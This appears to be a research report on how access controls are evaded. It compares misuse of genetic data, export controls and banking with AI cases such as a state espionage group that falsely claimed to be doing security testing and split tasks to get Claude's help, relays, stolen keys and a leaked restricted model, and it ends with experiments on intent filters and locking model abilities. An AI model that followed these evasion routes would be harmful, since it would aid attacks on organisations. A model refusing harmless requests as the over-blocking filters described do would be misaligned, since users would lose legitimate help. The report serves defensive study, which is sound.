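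## Case records: how the older regimes were evaded

Court records, official investigations and press reports can show how a particular person evaded a control, which statistics about drugs, money and chips don't. These sources cover only schemes that somebody discovered.

### False purpose: a request about sex differences

In 2018 Bryan Pesta, a tenured professor at Cleveland State University, wanted to study whether genes help explain differences in intelligence test scores between racial groups. He needed genetic data and test results from about 9,500 young people in Philadelphia, which NIH keeps in its dbGaP database. NIH discourages research that could stigmatise a group, and Pesta's collaborators doubted it would approve the project. One of them, graduate student John Fuerst, emailed Pesta that a focus on sex differences would be "a sneaky way" to get the data, as McIntire reports in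 *Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for ‘Race Science’* (2026).

In his first request, in April 2018, Pesta proposed a study of cognitive differences between the sexes, and NIH approved it. By 19 September he had filed two more requests for the same data, one concerning ancestry and mental illness and the other concerning genetic scores for schizophrenia and educational attainment. Pesta was a professor and his university had vouched for him, so there was no forgery to detect. Fuerst could not have applied in his own name because he was a student.

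*Bryan Pesta v. Cleveland State Univ* (White, 2025), the appeals court's opinion in a lawsuit Pesta later brought, says that he renewed his second request in August 2019 without mentioning a paper that a journal had accepted the day before. The paper came out the day after the renewal and offered genetics as a partial explanation for the gap in test scores. Academics at other institutions complained to the university about it, and within weeks NIH ordered Pesta to stop using the data.

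NIH announced in May 2021 that Pesta had done research outside his second request, uploaded some of the data to an unapproved server in the Netherlands, and failed to report the paper. NIH banned him for three years, its most severe penalty ever for a researcher. The university dismissed him in 2022, and the court upheld the dismissal in November 2025. Pesta denies misleading NIH and told the university that his research focus had changed over time. In a petition to the US Supreme Court, Pesta (2026) argues that he lost his job after a landmark study, allegedly for breaking obscure rules, and that the university was equally at fault.

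For its first finding, NIH compared Pesta's second request, which was about mental health, with his own closing report, which described work on intelligence. It did not need to settle whether he had lied at the start, because a false purpose and an honest change of plan would both have broken the same rule. The best evidence of intent, Fuerst's email, came out only because Pesta sued.

The third request is harder to classify. It listed intelligence as one of the traits and proposed separate analyses of White and African American participants. McIntire reports that none of the requests explicitly described what the group intended, but a suspicious reviewer could have asked about these two details.

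### What the ban did not reach

While it was still investigating Pesta, NIH approved his request for a second dataset, from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study of more than 11,000 children. NIH did not answer when McIntire asked why. Pesta's collaborators were not eligible for the ABCD data, but the group has produced at least 16 papers from them. NIH also found that Fuerst apparently held data from the Philadelphia study and refused to destroy them. The penalty therefore worked on Pesta but hardly affected his collaborators, who, unlike him, had no job or access to lose.

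NIH has since required users of the ABCD data to complete training and pass a test. According to the ABCD Study's *Good open science improves the lives of America's youth*, the training covers responsible use of the data. The training should help researchers who don't know the rules, but people who plan to break them can also pass the test.

Another collaborator, Emil Kirkegaard, tried to get data from UK Biobank, a British charity that holds health and genetic data on about 500,000 volunteers. UK Biobank blocked his group because its members were not bona fide researchers. In October 2024 *The Guardian* reported on undercover footage in which members of the network claimed to have the data anyway. UK Biobank investigated and found no evidence that unapproved researchers had obtained any, according to Digital Health's *UK Biobank refutes claim that ‘race science’ group accessed data* (2024).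 The footage is weak evidence by itself, because UK Biobank had already caught Kirkegaard claiming to have access while he was still trying to get it. UK Biobank's screening of applicants seems to have stopped people who applied under their own names, whereas NIH dealt with a professor who applied on behalf of a group.

### An academic app with old permissions

Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology lecturer at the University of Cambridge, had a Facebook app registered through his university laboratory. In 2014 he agreed to collect data for Cambridge Analytica, a company that profiled voters for political campaigns. According to Phillips's opinion for the US Federal Trade Commission, *In the Matter of Cambridge Analytica, LLC*, the company wanted Kogan in particular because he already had an app. Facebook had just announced that new apps could no longer collect data about a user's friends, but it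 gave existing apps another year. Kogan converted the laboratory's app to commercial use and kept the older permissions.

The company recruited Americans to take paid surveys. Half of the first participants refused to share their Facebook data, so the app began promising not to download their names or anything else that identified them. It then collected their Facebook user IDs. About 250,000 to 270,000 people used the app, which also gathered data on 50 to 65 million of their friends. Cambridge Analytica was bankrupt and did not contest these facts, so no court tested them at trial.

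Journalists exposed the project in December 2015, seven months after Kogan had handed over the last of the data. Facebook demanded that the data be deleted, and both Kogan and Cambridge Analytica's British affiliate certified that they had complied, but the Commission found that other people or companies still had some of it. In 2018 Facebook began a fuller review of every app that used its data. *An Update on Facebook App Review* (Archibong, 2018) announced that Facebook was cutting off hundreds of thousands of inactive apps whose developers had not submitted them for review. The Commission also fined Facebook $5 billion for deceiving users about their control over their data.

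Facebook's mistake was to let the app keep its approval after the app's purpose had changed. If Facebook had reviewed the app again when its owner rewrote the terms of use, it might have noticed that a university project had become a business.

### Borrowed identity: other people's log-ins

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, told UK Biobank that somebody was selling its volunteers' data on Xianyu, an online marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff looked through more than 160 listings and found three that seemed to offer real records. One described data on all 500,000 volunteers. Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought anything.

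UK Biobank (2026) traced the data to projects it had approved at Chinese hospitals. The hospitals said that in one case a postgraduate who was not registered on the project had used a colleague's log-in, and in another a temporary employee had used a registered researcher's account. UK Biobank could not verify these explanations independently. It has no clear explanation for the third listing, in which a screenshot matched one hospital's project but the dataset matched another's.

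UK Biobank had checked the hospitals, their projects and their registered researchers. Since 2024 it had also required nearly all new work to take place on its online platform, where the original files were marked as non-downloadable. But researchers could still download their results, and nobody checked what those files contained. The sellers apparently modified the volunteers' records and exported them as results. The platform was close to a data enclave, but it lacked the output check that the US Census Bureau relies on.

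Ian Murray, the minister who announced the incident, told Parliament that it was not a leak but a legitimate download by an accredited organisation (Hansard's *UK Biobank Data* (2026)). UK Biobank's later investigation partly contradicts this. The organisations had approval, but the people who reportedly took the data did not, and exporting the records broke the contract.

UK Biobank banned the hospitals and closed the platform to everyone. At first it planned to limit the size of exported files and monitor exports daily (Collins, *A message to our participants*). It then decided to keep downloads closed until it could check them. It later planned to reopen the platform in phases from September without downloads, introduce limited manual checks later in the year and automate them by early 2027 (Collins, 2026, *UKB-RAP*). Institutions also have to prove that they have deleted data from finished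 projects. Because UK Biobank had no check on downloads in place, honest researchers lost access for months, and in mid-September some were still asking when they could resume work.

In 2024 an unidentified researcher in China also obtained the ABCD data by faking an affiliation with an American university, which evaded NIH's restrictions on certain countries. NIH told McIntire that it had made changes to prevent a repeat but did not describe them.

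### Front companies and shell companies

In November 2025 US prosecutors charged four people with sending Nvidia chips to China through Janford Realtor, a Florida company that had never sold any property. The indictment alleges that the group lied about where the chips were going and exported 400 of them, and that investigators stopped two later shipments. Screening the company's name against lists of restricted parties would probably have found nothing. But an estate agent ordering AI chips resembles the small bakery ordering sophisticated computers in BIS's guidance, and a seller who asked what the chips were for might have become suspicious.

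The money-laundering scandal at Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank, shows how shell companies can move large sums when nobody checks their claims against an outside record. Between 2007 and 2015, about €200 billion passed through foreign customers' accounts at the bank's Estonian branch. Many of these customers were companies or partnerships with no visible business, and the bank often did not know who owned them. In 2013 Howard Wilkinson, who ran Danske's trading unit in the Baltics, checked the UK's public company register and found that one British partnership had reported being dormant while it was moving large sums through the branch.

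Wilkinson told his superiors, but the branch kept serving foreign customers of this kind until 2015. The scale of the problem became public only after Danish journalists investigated. In 2022 Danske pleaded guilty to fraud in the United States and agreed to forfeit about $2 billion. It admitted that branch staff had helped customers hide the true nature of their transactions, so stricter questions from the same staff would have achieved little.

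### Insider help: a clinic that opened its own gate

Done Global, a US company, sold subscriptions for online treatment of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Its clinicians were supposed to decide whether each patient needed a stimulant such as Adderall, a Schedule II drug. According to prosecutors, the company kept first appointments under 30 minutes, limited the information prescribers had, and paid them for issuing prescriptions but not for follow-up care. This weakened the check for every patient, so patients had little need to lie convincingly. The scheme supplied more than 40 million pills.

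In November 2025 a federal jury convicted Done's founder, Ruthia He, and its clinical president, David Brody, of conspiring to distribute controlled drugs. After *Ruan*, prosecutors had to prove knowledge or intent, and company-wide policies are probably better evidence of either than one doctor's careless notes.

Newspapers reported on Done's prescribing in 2022, and that year, about two years before the first arrests, large pharmacy chains stopped filling its prescriptions for controlled drugs. As the second gatekeeper, a pharmacy chain receives prescriptions from many of a company's clinicians, so it can notice a pattern that no single appointment would reveal.

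### Diversion: chips and replicas

Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling. He and his company had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, using paperwork that misdescribed the goods and their recipients. In a related case, prosecutors allege that workers labelled the chips with a made-up brand name before shipping them.

In a larger case, from March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including one of its founders, with diverting servers that contained restricted chips. On paper, the servers went to a company in Southeast Asia, which placed orders worth about $2.5 billion. The indictment alleges that many of them continued to China and that the group set up non-working replicas in their place for inspectors to find. Super Micro was not named as a defendant.

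If the allegation is true, the inspectors confirmed only that the buyer had enough boxes. They would have learned more by switching on a random sample and comparing each machine's electronic serial number with the manufacturer's records, though even that would show only where the chips were on the day of the visit.

### Splitting: withdrawals just under $10,000

Dennis Hastert, a former speaker of the US House of Representatives, agreed to pay someone $3.5 million to conceal his past misconduct. He first withdrew the money in lots of $50,000. When bank staff asked about this in 2012, he switched to amounts below $10,000, the level above which banks must report cash transactions. He made 106 such withdrawals, totalling $952,000.

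Hastert told the FBI that he was keeping the cash because he didn't trust banks. He pleaded guilty in 2015 to evading the reporting rule and was sentenced to 15 months in prison. The money was his own, so he could legally have withdrawn it in large amounts and let the bank file its reports. Splitting the withdrawals also made him more conspicuous, because one customer had taken out nearly the same sum over a hundred times. Splitting works better when the pieces go through different gatekeepers, as when GAO's investigators ordered radioactive sources from two sellers.

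### Who raised the alarm

| Case | First known alarm |
|---|---|
| Pesta and the NIH data | Academics who read the published paper |
| Kirkegaard's group at UK Biobank | Staff who reviewed its application |
| Cambridge Analytica | Journalists |
| UK Biobank data for sale | An anonymous researcher |
| Danske Bank | An employee outside the branch's customer business |
| Done Global | Journalists and pharmacies |
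| Hastert's withdrawals | Bank staff who monitored his account |

Application review stopped one of these seven cases, and routine monitoring exposed another. In most of the others, somebody noticed the result of the misuse, such as a published paper or an advert, and reported it. Gatekeepers can make such reports more useful by keeping data traceable. UK Biobank could identify the hospitals from screenshots because it can match the coded identifiers in a dataset to the project that received it. After the incident became public, UK Biobank received a second anonymous tip, about a Chinese data-training company, and traced a screenshot in that company's materials to a university project.

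The larger set of violations that NIH confirmed is less dramatic. GAO lists 40 between July 2018 and May 2024, although ten were only failures to cite the database, which GAO doesn't count as security violations. Seven involved research outside the approved request, and another seven were security breaches, such as a compromised server. Many problems at UK Biobank also began as accidents. Researchers uploaded datasets to the code-sharing site GitHub so often that UK Biobank had to issue at least 80 legal takedown notices, according to BMJ Group's *Protecting health data at UK Biobank*.

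In the Pesta and Cambridge Analytica cases, nobody raised the alarm until more than a year after the misuse began, and by then copies existed in several places. After that, the gatekeeper relied on another attestation, this time that the user had deleted everything.

### The cases nobody found

We can't tell from these records which route of evasion is most common, because each route leaves a different amount of evidence. Academics caught Pesta because he published. Kirkegaard had suggested in an email to him that unpublished analyses would still be useful, because the group could use them to confirm its beliefs privately. Outside readers could not have complained about those analyses because they would never have seen them.

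Suppose 100 researchers misuse data and publish the results, while another 100 misuse data without publishing. If readers expose half of the first group and two of the second are discovered by chance, 50 of the 52 recorded cases (96%) will involve a publication. Anyone who relied on this record would put far too much effort into checking papers for misuse.

The table also omits successful refusals. NIH received about 47,200 requests for restricted data in the 2023 fiscal year and approved around 78%, leaving roughly 10,000 unapproved. Most presumably failed for ordinary reasons, such as a proposed use that did not fit the volunteers' consent. A few may have come from people who gave a false purpose, but rejected applicants rarely end up in court or in a newspaper. The table therefore probably makes application review look less useful than it is.

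McIntire counted at least 63 incidents of improper release, unapproved use or exposure to theft involving NIH's genetic data since 2007, against more than 92,000 approved requests. That is about one incident per 1,500 approvals, but NIH did not routinely audit users, so it may have missed others. Officials told GAO that none of the 40 confirmed violations involved China or the other listed countries. A violation by a researcher in China with a fake American affiliation would not have been counted as involving China until someone discovered the fake.

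## Case records: how AI access checks have been evaded

Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber misuse. Opening an ordinary paid account takes little more than a phone number, a payment card and an address in a supported country. After that, the main barriers are the model's refusals, the filters around it and any misuse the company detects later. Most known cases of evasion involve ordinary accounts without unlocked abilities, and most of the evidence comes from Anthropic.

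### An espionage campaign described as security testing

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed a group using its programming tool, Claude Code, to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful.

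Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, so the operators said they worked for legitimate security firms and were doing defensive testing. They also divided each attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. Nobody asked them to prove that the firms existed or that the targets had agreed to a test. Applicants for Red Team Access must now prove that their firm exists, but they don't have to prove that the target has agreed to a test.

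The story was believed long enough for the group to launch its campaign, but the sustained activity eventually led to its detection. At the campaign's peak, the group made thousands of requests, often several a second. Over the ten days after detection, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and passed information to the authorities. This fits the earlier model of monitoring, but some intrusions had already succeeded.

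Outsiders could verify very little of this. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reports security researcher Kevin Beaumont's complaint that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces of an attack. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* notes that without them, other organisations can't tell whether the same group attacked them. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared indicators privately.

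Critics also questioned how much Claude had contributed. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, but concedes that it sometimes invented credentials, so the operators had to check its results. Klein told CyberScoop that people had built the software that directed Claude, and that building it was the hardest part.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American service whose owner could watch them, and suggested that they wanted to be seen. If she is right, the case is weak evidence of how well monitoring would work against a group trying to hide.

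### Weapons and spyware, one piece at a time

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, an Iranian developer used free accounts to write spyware aimed at people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but it was less consistent when the developer split the work into ordinary-looking programming tasks across later, smaller sessions.

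A group in northern Yemen similarly hid the purpose of the rocket guidance software it was writing with Claude. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of its requests, but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, then returned to Claude within hours to work out why the test had apparently failed. Anthropic banned the accounts, but by then the group had built simulation tools that run without Claude.

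A procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to look for dual-use goods on behalf of Russian government and defence customers. The manager claimed that one order of German magnetic sensors was for civilian biomedical work. Requests for price quotes and tender documents looked routine by themselves, but the manager also had Claude write briefings that openly described the scheme as a way around European trade controls. A supplier would have seen only the cover story, whereas Anthropic could find both the cover story and the briefings in the same account.

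### Scientists in blocked countries

In May 2026 Anthropic's biology filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered a mosquito-borne virus in ways that might make it more dangerous. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but the work was planned for a military institute.

Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform hid its users' location and relied on a service with zero data retention, which left Anthropic with less to inspect. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay networks. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using subscriptions registered to new identities. The platform also began sending biology questions to other companies' more permissive models.

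In another case, the filters limited a bird flu researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which Anthropic estimated gave mostly clerical help. But the filters did not stop a customer of a different relay from using Opus 5 to draft a whole grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. The planned experiment was meant to weaken a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one.

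Anthropic doesn't claim that these scientists intended harm. When it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversary states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The scientists might have stated their purpose truthfully on a form and still left a reviewer unsure what to do. Anthropic concludes that a filter can't reliably identify intent in such work, and that models' strongest biology abilities belong in trusted access programmes. But these users got around location checks and filters, so the cases don't show whether vetting would have worked better.

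### Mythos Preview through a contractor

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited access to the partners in Project Glasswing. A small group who collect information about unreleased models on a private Discord channel started using it the same day. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), which draws on a Bloomberg investigation, reports that an employee of one of Anthropic's contractors appears to have helped them. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (2026) reports that the group also used information from an earlier leak at another AI company.

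Anthropic's choice of partners could not screen a contractor's employees or secure the contractor's systems. The group never had to pose as a partner, and nobody asked its members why they wanted access. The partners were also a risk. David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, thought that thousands of people at those companies probably had access and that this made a leak almost inevitable.

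Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a contractor's environment. It said it had no evidence that the access had gone beyond that environment or affected its core systems. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which is fairly strong evidence that it had access to the model. The group said it acted out of curiosity, and Bloomberg reported no cyberattacks.

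The group reportedly still had access when Bloomberg published its story two weeks later. Anthropic had either not noticed or not yet managed to cut the group off. Monitoring that looks for attacks would probably miss people who use a model harmlessly, so a gatekeeper also needs to check who is using each login.

Criminals have since tried to reach restricted models through other companies. A Russian-speaking group stole keys from an AI vendor's testing system, then attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. It tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. According to Anthropic, all of them failed.

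### Stolen and resold accounts

A thief can take over an AI account by copying an API key or a session token, the piece of data that keeps a user logged in. In *Inside the underground market for AI access*, Kirk (2026) reports that analysts at Okta, a login security company, found thousands of unexpired session tokens for technology and AI services, and dozens of working keys, in data stolen from 5,871 infected computers. One software architect received a bill for $25,000 of AI use that he had not authorised.

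Other resellers open accounts themselves, often under false names, and pool the free credits that companies offer to new customers. They sell access for 70% to 90% less than the official price. Okta found that one reseller had accidentally exposed figures showing it had 872 active users.

Qian (2026) studied the larger market in China, where relays sell access to Claude for as little as a tenth of the official price. Separate businesses supply the accounts, phone numbers and payment cards, so a relay can replace banned accounts within hours. Customers include professors, students and hobbyists, most of whom presumably use relays to save money rather than to get a dangerous model.

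Customers of unofficial resellers may not get the model they pay for. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 such resellers whose services appeared in 187 academic papers. Anonymous operators ran 15 of the resellers. The researchers tested 24 connections, each sold as a particular model, from three resellers, and 11 failed a check of the model's identity. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of medical exam questions correctly when the researchers used it directly, but only about 37% when they used it through the resellers.

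A stolen account also hides the attacker, because the activity appears under the owner's name. Anthropic describes an activist who used only stolen keys in a month-long campaign against European political parties and related organisations, and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. Verifying the account holder's identity would have pointed investigators to the victim of the theft.

Some AI developers use fraudulent accounts for distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 such accounts that it linked to Alibaba, and the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, tried to extract Fable's security skills but gave up because of the model's safeguards. Its staff switched to the older Opus 4.6 and a rival American model, both of which they judged to have weaker safeguards.

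### Identity checks and rented faces

In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* says certain uses or routine checks could trigger the request, and users could retry after a blurry photo and appeal a ban. Signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country can also trigger the request, and Anthropic bans accounts that fail verification.

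The co-founder of a Beijing start-up told The Information that his access to Claude Code stopped that month, although he didn't know whether the new rule was the cause. He switched to OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI also barred customers in China, but it did not ask for ID.

Qian reports that agents travel to poorer countries in Africa and Latin America to recruit people who will complete identity checks for someone else. Her evidence is informal conversations and desk research, and she gives no figures. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* cautions that her account relies largely on interviews and circumstantial evidence, some of it unverified.

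The black market around Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that scans people's eyes to prove they are human, is a precedent. Dealers obtained scans from people in Cambodia and Kenya and sold them for under $30. People who rent out their identity pass checks with genuine documents, like a hired "owner" at a bank, but they risk others reusing their faces to open fraudulent accounts in their name.

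The checks did not end the resale market. Anthropic linked 151 million exchanges between May and July, after the checks had begun, to Alibaba's campaign, and resellers were still advertising large discounts in the summer. But Anthropic checked only some users, so this doesn't show what checking every user would achieve.

### Accounts with unlocked abilities

None of these studies documents the resale of an account with unlocked abilities. The resellers that Okta examined offered ordinary versions of Opus, Sonnet and OpenAI's Codex. A limited search of news from October to December 2026 found no reports of abuse within the trusted access programmes, or of members removed for it. In Anthropic's cases up to August, the only misuse of Fable or Mythos-class models was one distillation campaign. AP reported that the bypass that led to the June order came from Amazon's researchers, not from an attacker.

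The lack of Mythos cases is only weak evidence that the programmes are secure. Anthropic's three tiers date from October, and a company may remove a member without announcing it. Before October, the Cyber Verification Program unlocked abilities on some Opus and Sonnet models, so it could have been abused without producing a Mythos case. Anthropic also says that some groups have tried to get restricted models through trusted access programmes.

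Some of the attackers it caught had the kind of record that applicants are asked to provide. An affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters claimed to have collected legitimate bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies the affiliate had broken into and extorted. A member of a Chinese-speaking espionage group had interned at one security company and was interviewing for a job at another.

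A thief could also skip the application and steal an approved member's key. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters used one stolen key for about three weeks. Anthropic now sets a seven-day limit on keys for approved organisations, which would have cut off that key sooner, although a thief still inside the victim's systems could have taken its replacement.

### How the alarm was raised

| Case | Check in place | Route of evasion | First known alarm | Response |
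|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign | Refusals and filters | False purpose, splitting | Anthropic's monitoring | Bans and warnings to targets |
| Rocket software | Location block, refusals and filters | Splitting | Anthropic's investigation | Bans |
| Platform for virus researchers | Location block and biology filter | Borrowed identity, substitution | A blocked request | Bans, but the operator returned |
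| Mythos Preview | Selection of partners | Insider help | Journalists | Investigation |
| Alibaba's distillation | Location block and account checks | Borrowed identity | Anthropic's monitoring | Bans, but the traffic moved |

People evade AI access checks by the same routes they use in medicine, exports, research data and banking. Readers, journalists or employees exposed most of the older cases, but in the AI cases the gatekeeper usually noticed the misuse. This contrast is probably exaggerated, because most of the AI cases come from one developer's account of what it caught. In the only case involving a model reserved for selected partners, journalists raised the alarm, as they did with Cambridge Analytica. Penalties also seem to matter less than they did for Pesta, who lost his job, because a relay operator loses only accounts and can replace them within days.

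## Experiments on models: judging purpose and locking abilities

Developers could rely less on checking applicants if a model could infer a user's intent from a request, or if a hazardous ability were missing from the model until the developer unlocked it. Researchers tested both ideas in 2025 and 2026.

### Reading intent from a request

Xu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent*, used 11 existing models, including GPT-5, as simple filters that scored requests from 0 (definitely harmful) to 4 (definitely harmless) and blocked anything below 2. They tested the filters with 100 harmful requests, disguised in eight known ways. Requests whose disguises showed obvious signs of manipulation got through 16% of the time or less on average, while those that resembled ordinary questions got through about 50% to 75% of the time.

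The researchers then had another model add detail to the harmful requests, hoping to make them look more normal. The two versions of this method passed the filters 96% and 87% of the time. A filter set up to look for this method did much better, and in one test let through only 8%. But the researchers didn't measure how many harmless requests it would also block.

They also asked 95 people how a model should respond to seven ambiguous requests. They warned the respondents that refusing could turn away normal users and that answering could help malicious ones.

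| Request | Answer | Not sure | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common gaslighting tactics, to recognise manipulation | 49.5% | 37.9% | 12.6% |
| Common scams, to check whether the user's parents fell for one | 53.7% | 32.6% | 13.7% |
| How a burglar in the news did it, out of curiosity | 47.4% | 29.5% | 23.1% |
| How scammers get personal information, to prevent it | 56.9% | 28.4% | 14.7% |
| How hackers broke into a website in the news | 23.2% | 42.1% | 34.7% |
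| Names of pornographic sites, to block them for a child | 9.5% | 17.9% | 72.6% |
| How someone made a bomb in a school laboratory | 12.6% | 21.1% | 66.3% |

Far more respondents would refuse a parent who wants to block websites than someone who is curious about a burglary, even though the parent has a better reason for asking. The respondents seem to have reacted more to the subject than to the reason. The survey is small and measures preferences, not skill at spotting liars, but it suggests that a developer can't settle these cases by copying what people would do.

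### Facts that the text does not contain

A filter that reads a request can only update what the developer already believed about the people who send such requests. By Bayes' rule,

odds of malice after reading = odds before × P(text | malicious) / P(text | honest).

A better filter estimates the last ratio more accurately. But an attacker who copies an honest user's wording pushes the true ratio towards 1, where even a perfect filter can't tell the attacker from the honest user. As in the cheap-talk model, the developer then has to treat everyone who sends that request alike. Xu and colleagues make the same point about identical requests, but add that a model might still give a limited answer that is useful and safe.

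Training can make a model better at reading the intent that a request reveals. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports that training on descriptions of users' intent improves safety classification. However, those descriptions are checked for whether they fit the user's prompt, so they can capture a goal that the wording implies but not one that the user left out.

Models also respond inconsistently to what the text does contain. Uppaal and colleagues wrote benign, ambiguous and malicious versions of the same task, keeping the type of harm and level of detail fixed. Small changes in wording often changed how models handled the ambiguous version. Presumably, better training could fix much of this inconsistency but would not reveal anything about the user's purpose.

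*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) applies a similar argument to AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. A program can check definitively whether a payment is below a limit, but it can only estimate whether the user intends the payment. A system that reports both results as "authorised" presents an estimate as a verified fact.

### Credentials inside a conversation

Users can add the missing facts themselves, but models handle such claims badly. In the cyber defence competition that Campbell and colleagues studied, models refused 28.7% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" but didn't mention authorisation. When students also said they had authorisation, models refused 50%. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found a similar effect in four small open-weight models, which refused more harmless requests when a claim of authority came first. The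 effect was much weaker in German than in French, which suggests that the models weren't weighing the claim itself.

Abbas and Xu (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, told five models that the user had helped to develop them. All five rejected the bare claim. The researchers then asked each model to write a test to distinguish a developer from an ordinary user. Claude refused, and ChatGPT wrote questions but maintained that the answers could not prove identity. Qwen, Mistral and Llama wrote tests, graded the answers and accepted the user as a developer, although the answers came from public information and general engineering knowledge.

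According to Qwen's and Mistral's replies, the new status gave the user no extra access, and Llama still refused to reveal secrets. The mistake would matter more if an application unlocked tools whenever its model labelled a user as verified. Abbas and Xu therefore want identity to come from a separate security system that the conversation can't change.

A filter that receives outside evidence of permission must still use it correctly. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, compared how filters treat the same operation with and without valid authorisation. Many of the blocks occurred because the filter never produced a usable decision, not because it correctly denied permission. A second reviewer removed some errors but also rejected valid permissions. A test that counted only blocked attacks would have scored some of these failures as successes.

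### Judging a request by its likely effect

In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) propose ignoring the claimed purpose. In their example, a user asks a model to copy files that probably contain passwords from cloud storage and then delete the activity logs. Three leading models refused or complied depending on how the request was introduced, although the actions were identical, so an attacker would choose an introduction that gets the model to comply.

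The framework rates five properties of a request:

- how much of an attack the answer would carry out
- how much harm that attack could do
- how much expertise the answer demonstrates
- how much it would improve someone's defences
- how often legitimate users ask for such a thing

Scanning a program for flaws, for instance, contributes little to an attack. Writing an exploit for each flaw contributes a meaningful part, and finding and attacking targets as well would complete nearly all of it. A developer chooses which combinations of risk and defensive benefit to allow. The strictest example policy allows a request only if its risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate.

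The ratings can separate requests that standard lists of attack techniques group together. For example, making a program start automatically on Windows and doing the same on a Cisco network device count as one technique. Administrators routinely do the first, while the second is less common, takes more expertise and could do more harm.

This approach makes lying about purpose pointless, because the model would ignore any stated purpose, true or false. A penetration tester and a criminal who ask for the same exploit get the same answer, so the developer still has to decide whether to block both. Linder and colleagues suggest more permissive rules for users who have passed stronger verification, which again requires an access check.

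Linder and colleagues have not built an automatic version of their framework. They relied on experts to rate requests, and the experts sometimes disagreed. The framework also rates each request separately, so a user could evade it by splitting a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. Linder and colleagues cite the espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025 as an example.

### Three kinds of lock

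The most common lock is a filter around a model that can still do the hazardous work. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) measured the filter separately from the model on a set of harmless requests that look dangerous. The filter blocked 17.4% of them before Claude Opus 5 could finish an answer, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. The filter therefore caused about three-quarters of the unnecessary refusals.

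A second lock is to train the public model to refuse hazardous requests and give approved users a variant that refuses less, such as OpenAI's Cyber models. The public model still has most of the underlying ability. Researchers have also trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt includes a password. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which a few demonstrations were enough to recover such an ability without the password.

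The third lock keeps the hazardous knowledge in parts of the model that the developer can remove. The simplest way to get a model without that knowledge is data filtering, or leaving the relevant text out of training. But a developer who wants one model with virology, another with cybersecurity and a third with neither needs three training runs. Gradient routing is meant to achieve the same result with one run.

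### How GRAM gives each domain its own module

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, call their version GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. A language model consists of layers, and each layer contains a large block of artificial neurons. GRAM keeps this core block and adds a much smaller module beside it for each restricted domain. With four domains, the output of the combined blocks is

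output = core + m₁ × module₁ + m₂ × module₂ + m₃ × module₃ + m₄ × module₄

where each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off.

During training, the model predicts the next piece of a text, and an algorithm calculates how to change the model's parameters to reduce the error. These calculated changes are called gradients. In gradient routing, a label on the text determines which parameters may change.

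1. The developer labels each text as general or as part of one restricted domain.
2. On virology papers, the core and the virology module work together. The module's parameters always change, but the core's change only half the time, so the module picks up much of the specialised knowledge.
3. On general text, the core always changes. One time in five, a randomly chosen module is also on and changes too, which trains the core to work well with or without the modules.
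4. After training, the developer switches on the modules that a user has approval for and leaves out the others.

The proportion in the second step is a compromise. In a smaller experiment, letting the core learn from all the restricted text improved the unlocked abilities, but the model retained more of the restricted knowledge when the modules were off. When the core learned from none of the restricted text, the separation was cleaner, but the model was worse at everything it was supposed to keep.

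### Results against filtering and unlearning

Roland and colleagues measure performance with a compute ratio. If a model predicts virology papers as well as an ordinary model did after 60% of its training, its ratio for virology is 0.6. The ratio should be close to 1 for unlocked domains and as low as possible for locked ones.

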